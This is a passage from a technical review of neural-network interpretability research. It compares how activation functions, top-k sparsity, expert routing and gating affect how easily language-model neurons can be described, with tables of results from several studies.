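| Experts | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
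| GELU | ordinary | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | favours sparsity | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | ordinary | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | favours sparsity | 0.428 | 0.840 |

With the ordinary router, ReLU raised reconstruction by 0.095 and barely changed coverage. About 313 of the 4,096 neurons in the two chosen experts were non-zero. The sparsity router reduced this to about 166, compared with 4,091 for GELU, but improved the scores only slightly.

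One measure can rise without the other because they measure different things. Suppose a neuron fires on 30% of the positions with a white knight on f3 and on no others. Its F1 score is only 0.46, but it is useful for reconstructing the board because predicting a white knight on f3 whenever it fires is always correct. The ReLU model probably had more neurons like this, for which "fires only when a white knight is on f3" is a true but incomplete description.

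The gain must come from the different weights that the model learned with ReLU, not from the exact zeros themselves. Both measures set the threshold as a fraction of the neuron's highest activation and let that fraction vary, so only the order of the positive activations matters. ReLU and GELU both preserve the order of positive pre-activations, so switching that layer of a trained GELU model to ReLU would in principle leave its scores unchanged.

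In ordinary models without experts, however, ReLU did not help:

| Activation function | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| GEGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 |

ReLU scored below GELU on both measures, and SoLU, which human raters had preferred, did far worse on reconstruction. Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong empirical support. Their results for sparsity are not entirely consistent, because in another experiment, which varied model size, making activations sparser with ReLU or by keeping only the largest ones usually raised coverage.

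The tables don't show how much the scores vary between training runs, so small differences may be noise. How the model is trained also matters at least as much as the activation function. Starting the full expert model from a trained ordinary model, instead of from scratch, raised reconstruction from 0.657 to 0.840, about twice the gain from ReLU.

The comparison may also be biased against GEGLU. Its neurons can have large negative activations, which neither measure counts. If Yang and colleagues kept the number of parameters equal here too, the GEGLU layer had a third fewer neurons. That alone would probably lower its coverage, because a wider layer has more candidate neurons for each statement. Wider layers did score higher in their experiments.

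A layer could score perfectly even if most of its neurons were hard to describe. It would need only one neuron that clearly matched each of the 768 statements, while thousands of others could respond to mixtures too jumbled to describe.

### Superposition in a toy model

An informal exercise offers a little evidence on whether a hard cut-off leads to more or less superposition. It used the toy model that squeezes many features into a few dimensions, but with 26 activation functions besides ReLU, and made features absent increasingly often, from 0% to 99.9% of the time. The amount of superposition varied a lot between functions, but the losses hardly differed.

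Squared ReLU behaved much like ReLU. SoLU had more superposition than ReLU when features were common and less when they were rare, though with many more weak overlaps. The results for GELU are hard to interpret because, according to the write-up, it had less superposition than ReLU as features became rarer but was also among the functions with the most.

The judgments came from looking at plots, with no predictions made beforehand. The toy model also applies its activation function when it recovers the features, not in a hidden layer of neurons. At best, the exercise shows that the activation function can affect how features overlap, not whether a language model's neurons become easier to describe.

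### When is a smooth neuron silent?

Testing a description requires some passages on which the neuron is inactive. The usual convention counts every activation at or below zero as inactive, which is accurate for ReLU. But GELU can produce negative activations, such as −0.159, that affect the layer's output. The description then leaves out the effect of these activations, and its score doesn't fall.

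Gated neurons are even harder to describe because the gate and the linear projection can each be positive or negative. *GLUScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting these neurons, shows separate examples for each of the four sign combinations, which sometimes have quite different functions. A SwiGLU neuron with a gate pre-activation of 3 and a projection of −2 has an activation of about −5.7, and a test that counts only positive activations would miss this strong response.

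Even ranking words by a neuron's average activation can mislead researchers about what it responds to when the activation function is smooth. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is always −0.3 on one word and always −2 on another. GELU turns these into −0.115 and −0.046, so the second word ranks higher even though it is further from making the neuron fire. ReLU would give zero for both. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines a model in which nearly two thirds of pre-activations fall where GELU's output rises as its input falls. With the model held fixed, changing only the function applied before averaging was enough to reproduce a pattern of a few recognisable inputs followed by an incoherent remainder. Some of a GELU neuron's apparent incoherence may therefore come from how researchers summarise its activations.

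A threshold above zero doesn't make the activation functions fully comparable. A pipeline from the research group EleutherAI can highlight only the tokens whose activation is above a chosen share of the example's highest activation. If that share is 10%, a token with a positive pre-activation at 30% of the example's maximum is highlighted with ReLU. With squared ReLU, the same token's activation is only 9% of the highest, so it isn't highlighted for the explaining model.

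### Rare firing can raise the score

Yang and colleagues tested each description of a neuron in their language models on 100 passages that activated the neuron and 100 that didn't. They took ten of the activating passages from each tenth of the neuron's range of firing strengths, so the test covers weak firing. But using equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages still favours neurons that fire rarely.

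Two equally incomplete descriptions can get different scores if one describes more common text. For example, one neuron might fire on half of all legal passages and be described as "legal text", while another fires on half of all passages with a past-tense verb and is described as "past tense". If 1% of passages are legal, almost none of the passages where the first neuron is silent are legal, so a perfect judge using the description scores above 0.99. If 60% of passages contain a past-tense verb, so do 43% of the passages where the second neuron is silent, and the score is only 0.79.

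*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 when the other examples were random tokens. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which are too rare to appear often in a random sample.

Another problem is that few passages contain no firing from a neuron that fires often. If a neuron fires independently on 11% of tokens, only about 2% of 32-token passages contain no firing, compared with 97% for a neuron that fires on one token in a thousand. A sparser model could therefore score better simply because the passages where its neurons don't fire are easier to find and recognise. A fairer test would compare neurons with similar firing rates and include passages that nearly fit the description but cause no firing, such as legal text on which the first neuron doesn't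 fire.

### The missing comparison

No one appears to have trained ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU language models of the same size on the same text and then compared how well people or other models can describe their neurons. Zhang and colleagues trained closely matched models with four kinds of layer, and *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in closely matched models of up to 30 billion parameters, but both comparisons concern capability or efficiency.

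The models would have to match in where they place normalisation, as well as in size. The 350-million-parameter OPT model uses ReLU, as the other sizes do, but it places normalisation differently and lacks the neurons tied to a few word sequences that Voita and colleagues found in the other sizes. It lacks them even though ReLU produces exact zeros, which Voita and colleagues argue are inherently interpretable. A change in normalisation could therefore hide the effect of the activation function or be mistaken for it.

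*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* proposes a way to make such comparisons without human raters. Researchers label text for a known property, such as being in French, and train a classifier to detect it using only a few neurons. If the classifier needs one neuron in the ReLU model and ten in the GELU model, the property is more concentrated in the ReLU model. The same labelled text works for every model, but the method finds only properties that someone thought to label. It also can't easily distinguish one feature spread over ten neurons from ten narrower features that each have their own neuron.

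## Does forcing only a few neurons to fire make a layer easier to describe?

When only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer of a small language model can fire on each token, the neurons are much easier to describe in words than those of ordinary ReLU models. The exact formula for the layer's output on one token is also very short. But the model needs about eight times as many neurons as an ordinary one to predict text equally well, so a full description of its layers is longer.

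### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple language. Each feed-forward layer applies ReLU and then keeps only the K largest activations:

FF(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The vector x has 256 entries. The number of neurons takes seven values from 256 to 16,384, and K is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited, which gives 35 models. Each model trained on about 4.9 billion tokens with the same random seed and the same order of text. With a single seed, we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

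Top-k fixes the number of active neurons on every token, whereas a penalty on activations, which researchers have tried in larger models, only lowers the average number. Top-k also completely removes the signals of neurons outside the top k. SoLU only shrank weak signals, and the LayerNorm after it could amplify them again.

With the active neurons fixed, the layer is exactly linear, as a plain ReLU layer is. For K = 8, the matrix M is a sum of eight rank-one terms. The output can jump at a boundary between two sets of active neurons, which doesn't happen in a plain ReLU layer. When the eighth and ninth neurons swap places, both have the same positive activation a, and the output jumps by a(v₉ − v₈). If all eight active neurons had activation a, and output vectors of length 1 in independent directions, the output would have a length of about 2.8a and the jump about 1.4a. The eighth neuron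 is the weakest of the eight, so the jump is typically a smaller fraction of the output than this.

But the boundaries are farther away. If the 8,192 pre-activations are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and the input weight vectors have length 1, the nearest boundary is roughly 0.025 away on average, about five times as far as in the earlier estimate for a ReLU layer of 4,096 neurons with 99% sparsity.

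### Explanation scores

Korznikov and colleagues chose the model with 8,192 neurons per layer and K = 8 for closer study. They scored 100 of its neurons, picked at random, with the same kind of automated test that Ye and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether each of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

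| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| ReLU, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| ReLU, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| ReLU and top 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

All four models use ReLU, which has a hard cut-off and produces exact zeros, so the gain from 0.667 to 0.866 comes from limiting how many neurons fire, not from the activation function. The ordinary ReLU models score low despite their natural sparsity, which suggests that a hard cut-off alone does not make neurons easy to describe. Greater width seems to help a little, but the intervals of neighbouring widths overlap.

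Part of the gain may come from how rarely the neurons fire. An average neuron in the sparse model fires on about 0.1% of tokens. The test uses equal numbers of passages that activate the neuron and passages that don't, which favours neurons that fire rarely. In the earlier example of legal text and past-tense verbs, this alone made the scores of two equally incomplete descriptions differ by 0.2, as much as the gap here. Korznikov and colleagues don't compare neurons with similar firing rates.

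They do provide evidence that doesn't depend on the score. They inspected 20 random neurons by hand, at several firing strengths, and found a specific concept for each. One responds to planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", one to the moral at the end of a story and one to loud noises. Another neuron's weights also support its description. It fires on "good" and "great", and its input weights point towards the embeddings of "Good" and "Excellent".

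Neurons sometimes match their descriptions less well when they fire weakly. One neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprising object appears, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow". At half of its maximum it also fires on "day" in "Earlier that day", and at a tenth it fires on "that" in "she heard that her older brother", where no surprising object follows. But the neuron for morals still fits its description well at a tenth of its maximum, where it fires on "learned that".

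### Small circuits

If few neurons are active and each has a clear meaning, a short list of them might explain a whole prediction. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues ranked the neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that preserves it. They used two ratios:

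F = P(only the circuit's neurons) / P(full model)

C = P(all neurons except the circuit's) / P(full model)

A circuit of eleven neurons had F = 0.96 and C = 0.20, compared with F = 1 and C = 0 for a perfect circuit. Some of its neurons in the first two layers respond to words such as "for" and "something" or to a character's hunger, and those in the last three layers promote verbs and "eat" itself. When the researchers set the neuron that responds to hunger to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

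They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, each with a next word to which the model assigns at least 80% probability. Fifteen of the 16 circuits reached F = 0.95 with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median size was 12 neurons.

| Next word | Neurons needed | F | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| eat | 11 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| table | 19 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
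| door | 49 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The "mirror" circuit is the shortest and the least complete. Three neurons are enough to produce the prediction, but without them the model still gives "mirror" 91% of its original probability, evidently because other neurons that the circuit omits also support the word.

As a control, removing 11 random neurons leaves the probability of "eat" almost unchanged. This control is weak because the model is so sparse. A ten-token prompt activates at most about 400 of the 40,960 neurons in the five layers, so a random set of 11 usually contains no active neurons.

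The circuits also leave attention intact, so they describe only part of the computation. It is unclear how much smaller top-k makes the circuits, because Korznikov and colleagues report none for their ordinary ReLU models, and Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in language models without imposed sparsity.

### The cost in width

To measure what the limit costs, Korznikov and colleagues fitted one formula to the final loss of all 35 models:

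loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

Here M is the number of neurons divided by 256. The formula explains 94% of the variation. Lowering K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that very sparse models may not have to perform worse.

The trade looks less favourable when we start from an ordinary ReLU layer instead of from K = 64. The unlimited model with the same loss as the main sparse model has 1,024 neurons per layer, so limiting the layer to eight active neurons requires eight times the width. The formula is also too imprecise for fine comparisons. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, which reached 1.466, and this error is more than half of the predicted effect of going from K = 64 to K = 8.

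Adding neurons brings diminishing returns because a larger share of them die. A top-k neuron learns only from tokens on which it is among the K strongest, so it can die even if its pre-activation is often positive. In the main model, an average neuron is among the K strongest on only 16 of the 16,384 tokens in a batch. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers gave new random weights to any neuron that had fired less than once in 200,000 tokens. Even so, 3.5% of the main model's neurons were dead at the end, meaning that they fired on less than one validation token in a million. With twice as many neurons per layer (16,384), 15.7% were dead at K = 16 and 22.9% at K = 8. Doubling the main model's width at K = 8 therefore raised the number of live neurons by only about 60%.

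Top-k may also harm performance more on ordinary text. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models on about 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. They applied top-k to the vector that passes from one layer to the next, not to the feed-forward neurons, and kept 64 of its 1,024 entries in the first 22 of 24 layers. Perplexity rose from 11.8 to 15.0. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 56% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. When the vector was twice as wide, accuracy was 33% with the limit and 64% without it. Accuracy on one word-prediction test rose slightly, and Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the limit does not materially harm performance.

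Takahashi and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activation spreads over the vocabulary. This token entropy was between 6 and 7 in the sparse models and mostly between 8 and 9.5 in the ordinary ones, so each entry in the sparse models responded to fewer words. Sparsity alone produces some of this difference, because an entry that is zero on 94% of tokens will average zero on many rare words, whether or not the remaining words have anything in common.

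### What a dense copy does with the same features

Korznikov and colleagues used the sparse model to test the superposition hypothesis with features learned through real training on text. They trained a layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could fire, to imitate the 8,192-neuron middle layer of the main model. The copy left about 8% of the variation in the output unexplained.

To see how the copy represented each sparse neuron, they averaged the activation of each of the copy's neurons over the tokens on which that sparse neuron fires. About 20 of the copy's neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Conversely, 80% of the total for each neuron in the copy came from about 150 sparse neurons. The second figure follows almost directly from the first, because if 8,192 sparse neurons are each spread over 20 of the copy's 1,024 neurons, each neuron in the copy has an average of 160 sparse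 neurons.

One neuron in the copy combined four unrelated functions. It helped predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". The same mixing appears in the copy's weights. A dense neuron's weights have a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the input weights of the sparse neurons it draws on, averaged in proportion to their shares. When the shares are shuffled, the similarity falls to about 0.15.

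The figure of 20 probably overstates how many of the copy's neurons store one feature. Up to eight sparse neurons fire together on each token, so the average for one of them also includes the copy's response to the others. Consistent with this, sparse neurons that often fired together occupied more similar sets of neurons in the copy.

Researchers could instead keep the dense layer and try to recover its features afterwards with a transcoder, an extra network trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input using a few active features from a large dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained one to imitate the sparse layer and gave it the correct dictionary size and K. It left only about 1% of the variation unexplained, but the average cosine similarity between a true output vector and its closest match was 0.71. For a sparse autoencoder, which uses only the layer's output, it was 0.46.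 A network can therefore imitate a layer almost perfectly and still have the wrong features, whereas the sparse model's own neurons do not need to be recovered in this way.

Imposing the limit after training takes less compute but is less effective. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) kept only the strongest 50 or so activations in ordinary gated layers. The top activations of single neurons were then about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but over a broader range of activation the neurons still had several meanings.

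### Shorter for each token, longer for the whole layer

The sparse model and the ReLU model with 1,024 neurons per layer predict text equally well, so we can compare the lengths of their descriptions directly. Each neuron has 256 input weights and 256 output weights. Korznikov and colleagues don't report how many neurons fire in the ReLU model, so we assume 10% in the table.

| One feed-forward layer | Top 8 | ReLU, same loss |
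|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Weights in the whole layer | 4.2 million | 520,000 |
| Active neurons on one token | 8 | about 102 |
| Weights of the active neurons | 4,096 | about 52,000 |
| Bits to name the active neurons | about 89 | about 480 |

The exact formula for one token is about 13 times shorter in the sparse layer, but the formula for the whole layer is eight times longer. The first ratio depends on the assumption that 10% of the ReLU neurons fire. If only 1% fired, the one-token formulas for the two layers would be almost equally long.

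Which layer has the shorter total description depends on how many tokens we want to explain. If we write down all the weights once, at 16 bits each, and then name the active neurons for each token, the sparse layer needs about 59 million more bits for its weights but about 390 fewer bits per token. Its total description becomes shorter after about 150,000 tokens. If someone wants to explain only a few predictions and has no copy of the weights, the dense layer takes fewer bits to write out in full, but the sparse layer takes far fewer if they write out only the neurons that fired.

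The comparison changes again if we describe the neurons in words. Leaving out the 3.5% that are dead, the sparse layer has about 7,900 neurons to describe, and the dense layer has 1,024. If each sparse neuron takes one phrase, the dense layer's description is shorter only if its neurons take fewer than about eight phrases each. But each dense neuron mixed about 150 features. At one phrase per feature, the dense layer's description would have about 150,000 phrases, almost 20 times as many as the sparse layer's.

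That figure applies to a layer trained to imitate the sparse one. The ReLU model with the same loss was trained directly on text and may carry fewer features, so its neurons could need shorter lists. Its low explanation score suggests that one phrase isn't enough, but we can't infer from the score whether eight would be. A sparse layer can therefore have more parameters and still take fewer words to describe, and the available figures make this the more likely outcome.

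### Selecting linear neurons

Top-k normally follows an activation function. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, removes the activation function and keeps only the selection. In the resulting layer, sgatlin, a separate gating network gives every neuron a score gᵢ and selects the eight highest in each of 16 parallel channels. The layer then computes

FF(x) = Σ gᵢ (kᵢ·x) vᵢ, over the 128 selected neurons

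The gating network can search many neurons with little compute because each neuron's score is the sum of two entries, one from each of two short lists. Two lists of a thousand scores each are enough for a million neurons.

While the selection stays the same, the layer is exactly quadratic in x, because each term multiplies a score, which is linear in x, by another linear function of x, as in a gated layer. If we fix the scores at their values for one token, the layer becomes a matrix of rank at most 128. This matrix is correct at that token but changes as soon as the input changes, much like the matrices that Golden obtains by freezing the gates of a SwiGLU model.

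This also helps to explain why, surprisingly, every activation function Schug added to the selected neurons made the model worse. The model had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on a large mixed text collection with 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Activation function on the selected neurons | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| Swish | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

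Selecting neurons and multiplying by the scores already makes the layer nonlinear. Adding ReLU would also set any selected neuron with a negative weighted sum to zero, so fewer than eight neurons per channel would contribute. ReLU was the worst of the three activation functions tested, though the differences between them were small compared with the benefit of using none.

In comparisons with equal computation, sgatlin performed competitively with GELU, SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts layers, but the models were not necessarily the same size. By Schug's scaling rule, the 1.2-billion-parameter model has 92,416 neurons in each layer, about 60 times as many as a plain GELU model of the same depth and vector size. The 128 active neurons have about 164,000 weights and the whole layer has about 118 million, so the two lengths differ by a factor of about 720, somewhat less than the factor of 1,024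 in the Sparse Transformer's layer.

Schug studied interpretability in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, using the whole list of scores on a token as the basic unit rather than the single neuron. The lists from one layer formed clusters when plotted in two dimensions. Punctuation marks had their own clusters, the forms of "to be" grouped together, and characters' names lay close to pronouns.

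Schug then explained new tokens by looking up the tokens in other stories with the most similar scores. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, and those for the name "Max" were mostly other names. For "wore", even the closest matches had scores far from its own and no apparent connection with the word. Such a description is a list of examples that depends on which stories are in the database.

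A third test used pairs of facts that often occur in the stories, such as "The turtle was slow". Schug ran the model on one noun while substituting the scores from another noun, and measured how far the model's preference moved from the first adjective to the second:

effect = (m(substituted) − m(first noun)) / (m(second noun) − m(first noun))

where m is the difference between the two adjectives' scores before the softmax. A value of 1 would mean that the selection alone carries the fact. The effects were only moderate. They were larger at the noun than at the word just before the prediction, and larger when all layers changed together than when one did.

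Between 97% and 99% of the neurons fired at least once in 128 stories, so few if any were dead. But Schug didn't run the same analyses on an ordinary layer, whose activations might form similar clusters. Schug also didn't score descriptions of single neurons. The results show that the selections have a recognisable structure, but not that they are easier to describe than the active set of a ReLU layer.

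### Sparsity as a training aid

The limit on how many neurons fire can be removed after training. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) added gates that select k units from the feed-forward neurons and attention units and switch off the rest. The model made two predictions for each text, one with the gates and one without, and training minimised the sum of the two losses. The researchers then removed the gates, leaving a standard transformer.

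They trained eight-layer models with about three million parameters on TinyStories. In the "local" version, each layer chooses its own active units. In the "global" version, a first pass through the whole model chooses them for every layer. These are the results for the local version:

| k | Circuit edges | Active autoencoder features | Perplexity | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 79 | 7.22 | 5.73 | 0.44 |
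| 8 | 36 | 5.00 | 6.47 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 30 | 4.01 | 6.58 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 54 | 4.90 | 6.55 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 36 | 5.33 | 6.58 | 0.70 |

The circuit edges are the connections that an automated search kept for a task in which the model must identify who receives an object. The autoencoder feature count is the average number of features a sparse autoencoder needed to reconstruct one layer's output. Both counts fell in every gated model, including the global ones. Ferrao and colleagues scored neuron descriptions for only one gated model, the global one with k = 2, and the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.46. This score is the correlation between the real activations and those a language model predicts from the description, so it is not comparable with the Sparse Transformer's score.

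A stricter limit did not reliably give simpler models, since circuits had more edges at k = 2 than at k = 8. The search also used the same cut-off for every model, without a check that the circuits were equally faithful. If the gates shrank the effects of individual connections, more connections would fall below the cut-off even if the computation were no simpler.

Changes in the neurons themselves support the claim better. In the last four layers, neurons in an ordinary model responded to seven or eight types of word on average, while neurons in the gated model responded to between three and six. In the first four layers, the two models were almost the same.

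Ferrao and colleagues conclude that interpretability rose while overall sparsity fell. They infer the fall in sparsity from the L1 norm, which was higher in every gated model. This inference is doubtful because the L1 norm measures size, not the number of zeros, whether it is taken over activations or weights (the paper describes it both ways). For example, the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) have a higher norm (4) than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) (2), but one active neuron instead of four. A gated model with fewer but stronger activations could therefore have a higher norm and still be sparser.

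Still, the model runs without gates, so nothing limits how many neurons are active. If its neurons are easier to describe, training can produce this benefit even when there is no short exact formula for each token. The benefit is modest compared with the Sparse Transformer's, and perplexity rose by 13% to 22%.

### Work that moves into attention

A layer might also become easier to describe because it does less. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) tested whether making the feed-forward layer sparse shifts computation into attention. They trained one-layer transformers on small arithmetic tasks, then removed the feed-forward layer and measured what the rest of the model could still do. Their sparse models use four experts, and a router picks one for each token. Three quarters of the neurons are therefore inactive on every token, but those in the chosen expert have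 a smooth cut-off.

One task is to add 7 to a three-digit number, as in 593 + 7 = 600. Every model in this comparison solved it perfectly while complete. Without the feed-forward layer, they got these shares of the digits right, averaged over five training runs:

| Feed-forward layer | Digits correct after removal |
|---|---|
| Plain, 256 neurons | 11.9% |
| Gated, same number of parameters | 9.7% |
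| Plain, 64 neurons | 23.7% |
| Four experts of 64 neurons, one per token | 44.3% |
| The same with an untrained router | 49.1% |
| The same with two experts per token | 18.7% |

The plain layer with 64 neurons has as much capacity for each token as a single expert, but attention takes over less of the work than it does when tokens are divided among experts. Dividing the tokens therefore has an effect separate from that of capacity per token. The router doesn't have to learn a meaningful division, because an untrained router had the same effect, within the variation between runs. Most of the effect disappeared when each token was sent to two experts.

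The experts could have learned the task without trained attention. When Smithline and Mascioli froze attention at its random starting weights, the mixture still learned to add 7 perfectly. When both parts were trained together, they split the computation differently.

How much work moves to attention depends on whether attention can do it. In addition modulo 113, which requires nonlinear steps, accuracy after removing the feed-forward layer was only 7.5% with experts and 1.3% with a plain layer. In a counting task, it was about 12% for both. These results come from one-layer models on tiny tasks, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models.

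The Sparse Transformer limits capacity for each token even more severely, and its circuits leave attention in place, so a similar shift could make its neurons look simpler than the model is. Korznikov and colleagues did not test for this. They could do so by removing the feed-forward layers from the sparse model and from the ReLU model with the same loss, then comparing how much each model's performance drops.

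Smithline and Mascioli also compared GELU with SiLU. With the feed-forward layer removed, the mixture of experts got 43.8% of the digits right with GELU and 44.3% with SiLU. Across all the tasks and kinds of layer, the two functions' results never differed by more than 2.7 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. However, one in five gated SiLU models failed to learn modular addition. The comparison did not include ReLU, so it covers only smooth cut-offs.

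Gating mattered more than the choice between GELU and SiLU. Networks often learn modular addition by representing numbers as waves of different frequencies, and a neuron is easy to describe if it responds to a single frequency. On average, a neuron's strongest frequency accounted for 34% of its variation in the plain layer and 17% in the gated layer. The results varied a lot between runs, so this gap is only about two standard errors. In one run, the figure was 36% for the gate and 37% for the linear projection, but only 22% for their product, which suggests that multiplying them caused the drop.

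The gated layer still contained the waves. Along the direction in which its activations varied most, the strongest frequency accounted for 49% of the variation, compared with 41% in the plain layer. Ten such directions captured nearly all of the variation in its 340 neurons, so the layer could be described much more briefly in terms of these directions than in terms of single neurons.

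## What is lost when a smooth layer is described by its strongly firing neurons alone?

Most current language models have smooth, gated layers and no limit on how many neurons can fire, so nearly every neuron contributes something on every token. A short description must omit most of these contributions. A list of one or two hundred neurons can account for almost everything the feed-forward layers contribute to one narrow behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". But descriptions of neurons usually ignore negative gate values, and removing these values from 1% of the neurons badly damaged grammar in two of three models.

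### Neurons that separate similar inputs

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested whether models use negative pre-activations. It focused on a small group called Wasserstein neurons, whose pre-activations have a distribution far from the usual bell curve.

To find these neurons, they ran each model on Wikipedia text and recorded every neuron's pre-activations, using the gate's pre-activations in gated layers. They rescaled each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed their Wasserstein distance from a standard normal distribution. This distance is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to form a bell curve. The Wasserstein neurons are the ones with the largest distances, about 1% of each layer.

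These neurons also tend to have very different pre-activations for similar inputs. Kong and colleagues measured this separately by dividing the difference between two pre-activations by the difference between the two input vectors. The two measures largely agree in Llama 3.1 8B, where 67% to 83% of the neurons in the top 1% on either measure were in the top 1% on both, depending on the layer.

One neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model, gives very different pre-activations to "for" and "the" in contexts where their input vectors are similar. In eight of the ten pairs of tokens that this neuron separated most, both pre-activations were negative. GELU preserves some of this difference. For example, it turns −0.7 and −3 into −0.17 and −0.004, while ReLU would turn both into zero. A description that lists only strong firing would show the neuron as inactive for both tokens in these pairs.

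### Removing only the negative side

To test whether the model depends on these values, Kong and colleagues replaced each chosen neuron's pre-activation p with max(p, 0) just before the activation function. Because SiLU returns zero at zero, this sets the activation to zero whenever p is negative and leaves it unchanged when p is positive. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1% is about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer, or about 4,600 in the whole model.

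Changing 2% of the neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Doubling it in Qwen3 8B required changing 5%. The same change to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

A model with higher perplexity might do worse on any test, so the researchers added a second control with the same rise in perplexity. They removed the negative side of the neurons closest to a bell curve, including more of these neurons until the perplexity matched. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

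They then tested grammar with two sets of sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs and covers many kinds of grammatical rule. TSE has about 350,000 pairs and covers only subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", and words such as "ever" that need a negative context. The last row for each model below is the average score on eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

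| Model and test | Unchanged | Top 1% | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other tests | 73.8% | 69.9% | 63.3% | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B, BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B, TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Mistral 7B, other tests | 73.2% | 72.3% | 65.1% | 73.2% |
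| Qwen3 8B, BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, other tests | 74.9% | 72.9% | 73.2% | 74.8% |

In Llama and Mistral, removing the negative side of the Wasserstein neurons reduced TSE performance to near chance, while the matched control slightly improved it. On the other tests, the control did far more damage. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, meaning that each of two interventions harms a different ability more. This is stronger evidence than a drop on one test, because neither intervention was more harmful on every test.

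The result is weaker for Qwen3, where changing the Wasserstein neurons also did slightly more damage than the control on the other tests. The damage was also mild for grammar as a whole, though severe for some constructions. All three models had modest losses on BLiMP, where Llama lost only 12% of its advantage over guessing, compared with about 85% on TSE.

In Llama, the change made determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles harder to predict than the matched control did, but not nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Early layers mattered most. Changing only the first four layers increased errors on words such as "ever" by 20%, and on BLiMP the largest effects were on ellipsis and subject-verb agreement.

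### Is it the sign that matters?

Kong and colleagues tried other changes to the activation function of the Wasserstein neurons. Replacing SiLU's gentle curve with a straight line for positive inputs made very little difference. Removing the positive side did more harm than removing the negative side, so most of the information seems to be in positive values. But when they reversed the sign of the negative outputs in the top 2% of neurons, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277, which was worse than removing the positive side.

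They conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. Some of the difference between reversing and removing negative outputs is expected, because reversing an output of −0.2 changes it by 0.4, while removing it changes it by only 0.2. It is more surprising that reversing the negative outputs did more harm than removing the positive ones, since SiLU never goes below −0.28 but has no upper limit.

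None of these tests replaced the negative values with their average. If a neuron's gate is slightly negative on most tokens, later layers may rely on its usual contribution. Setting the gate to zero removes both this constant part and any differences between tokens. A description could restore the constant part by adding only one fixed vector per layer. The example of "for" and "the" suggests that the differences matter too, but the experiments don't show how much of the damage comes from each.

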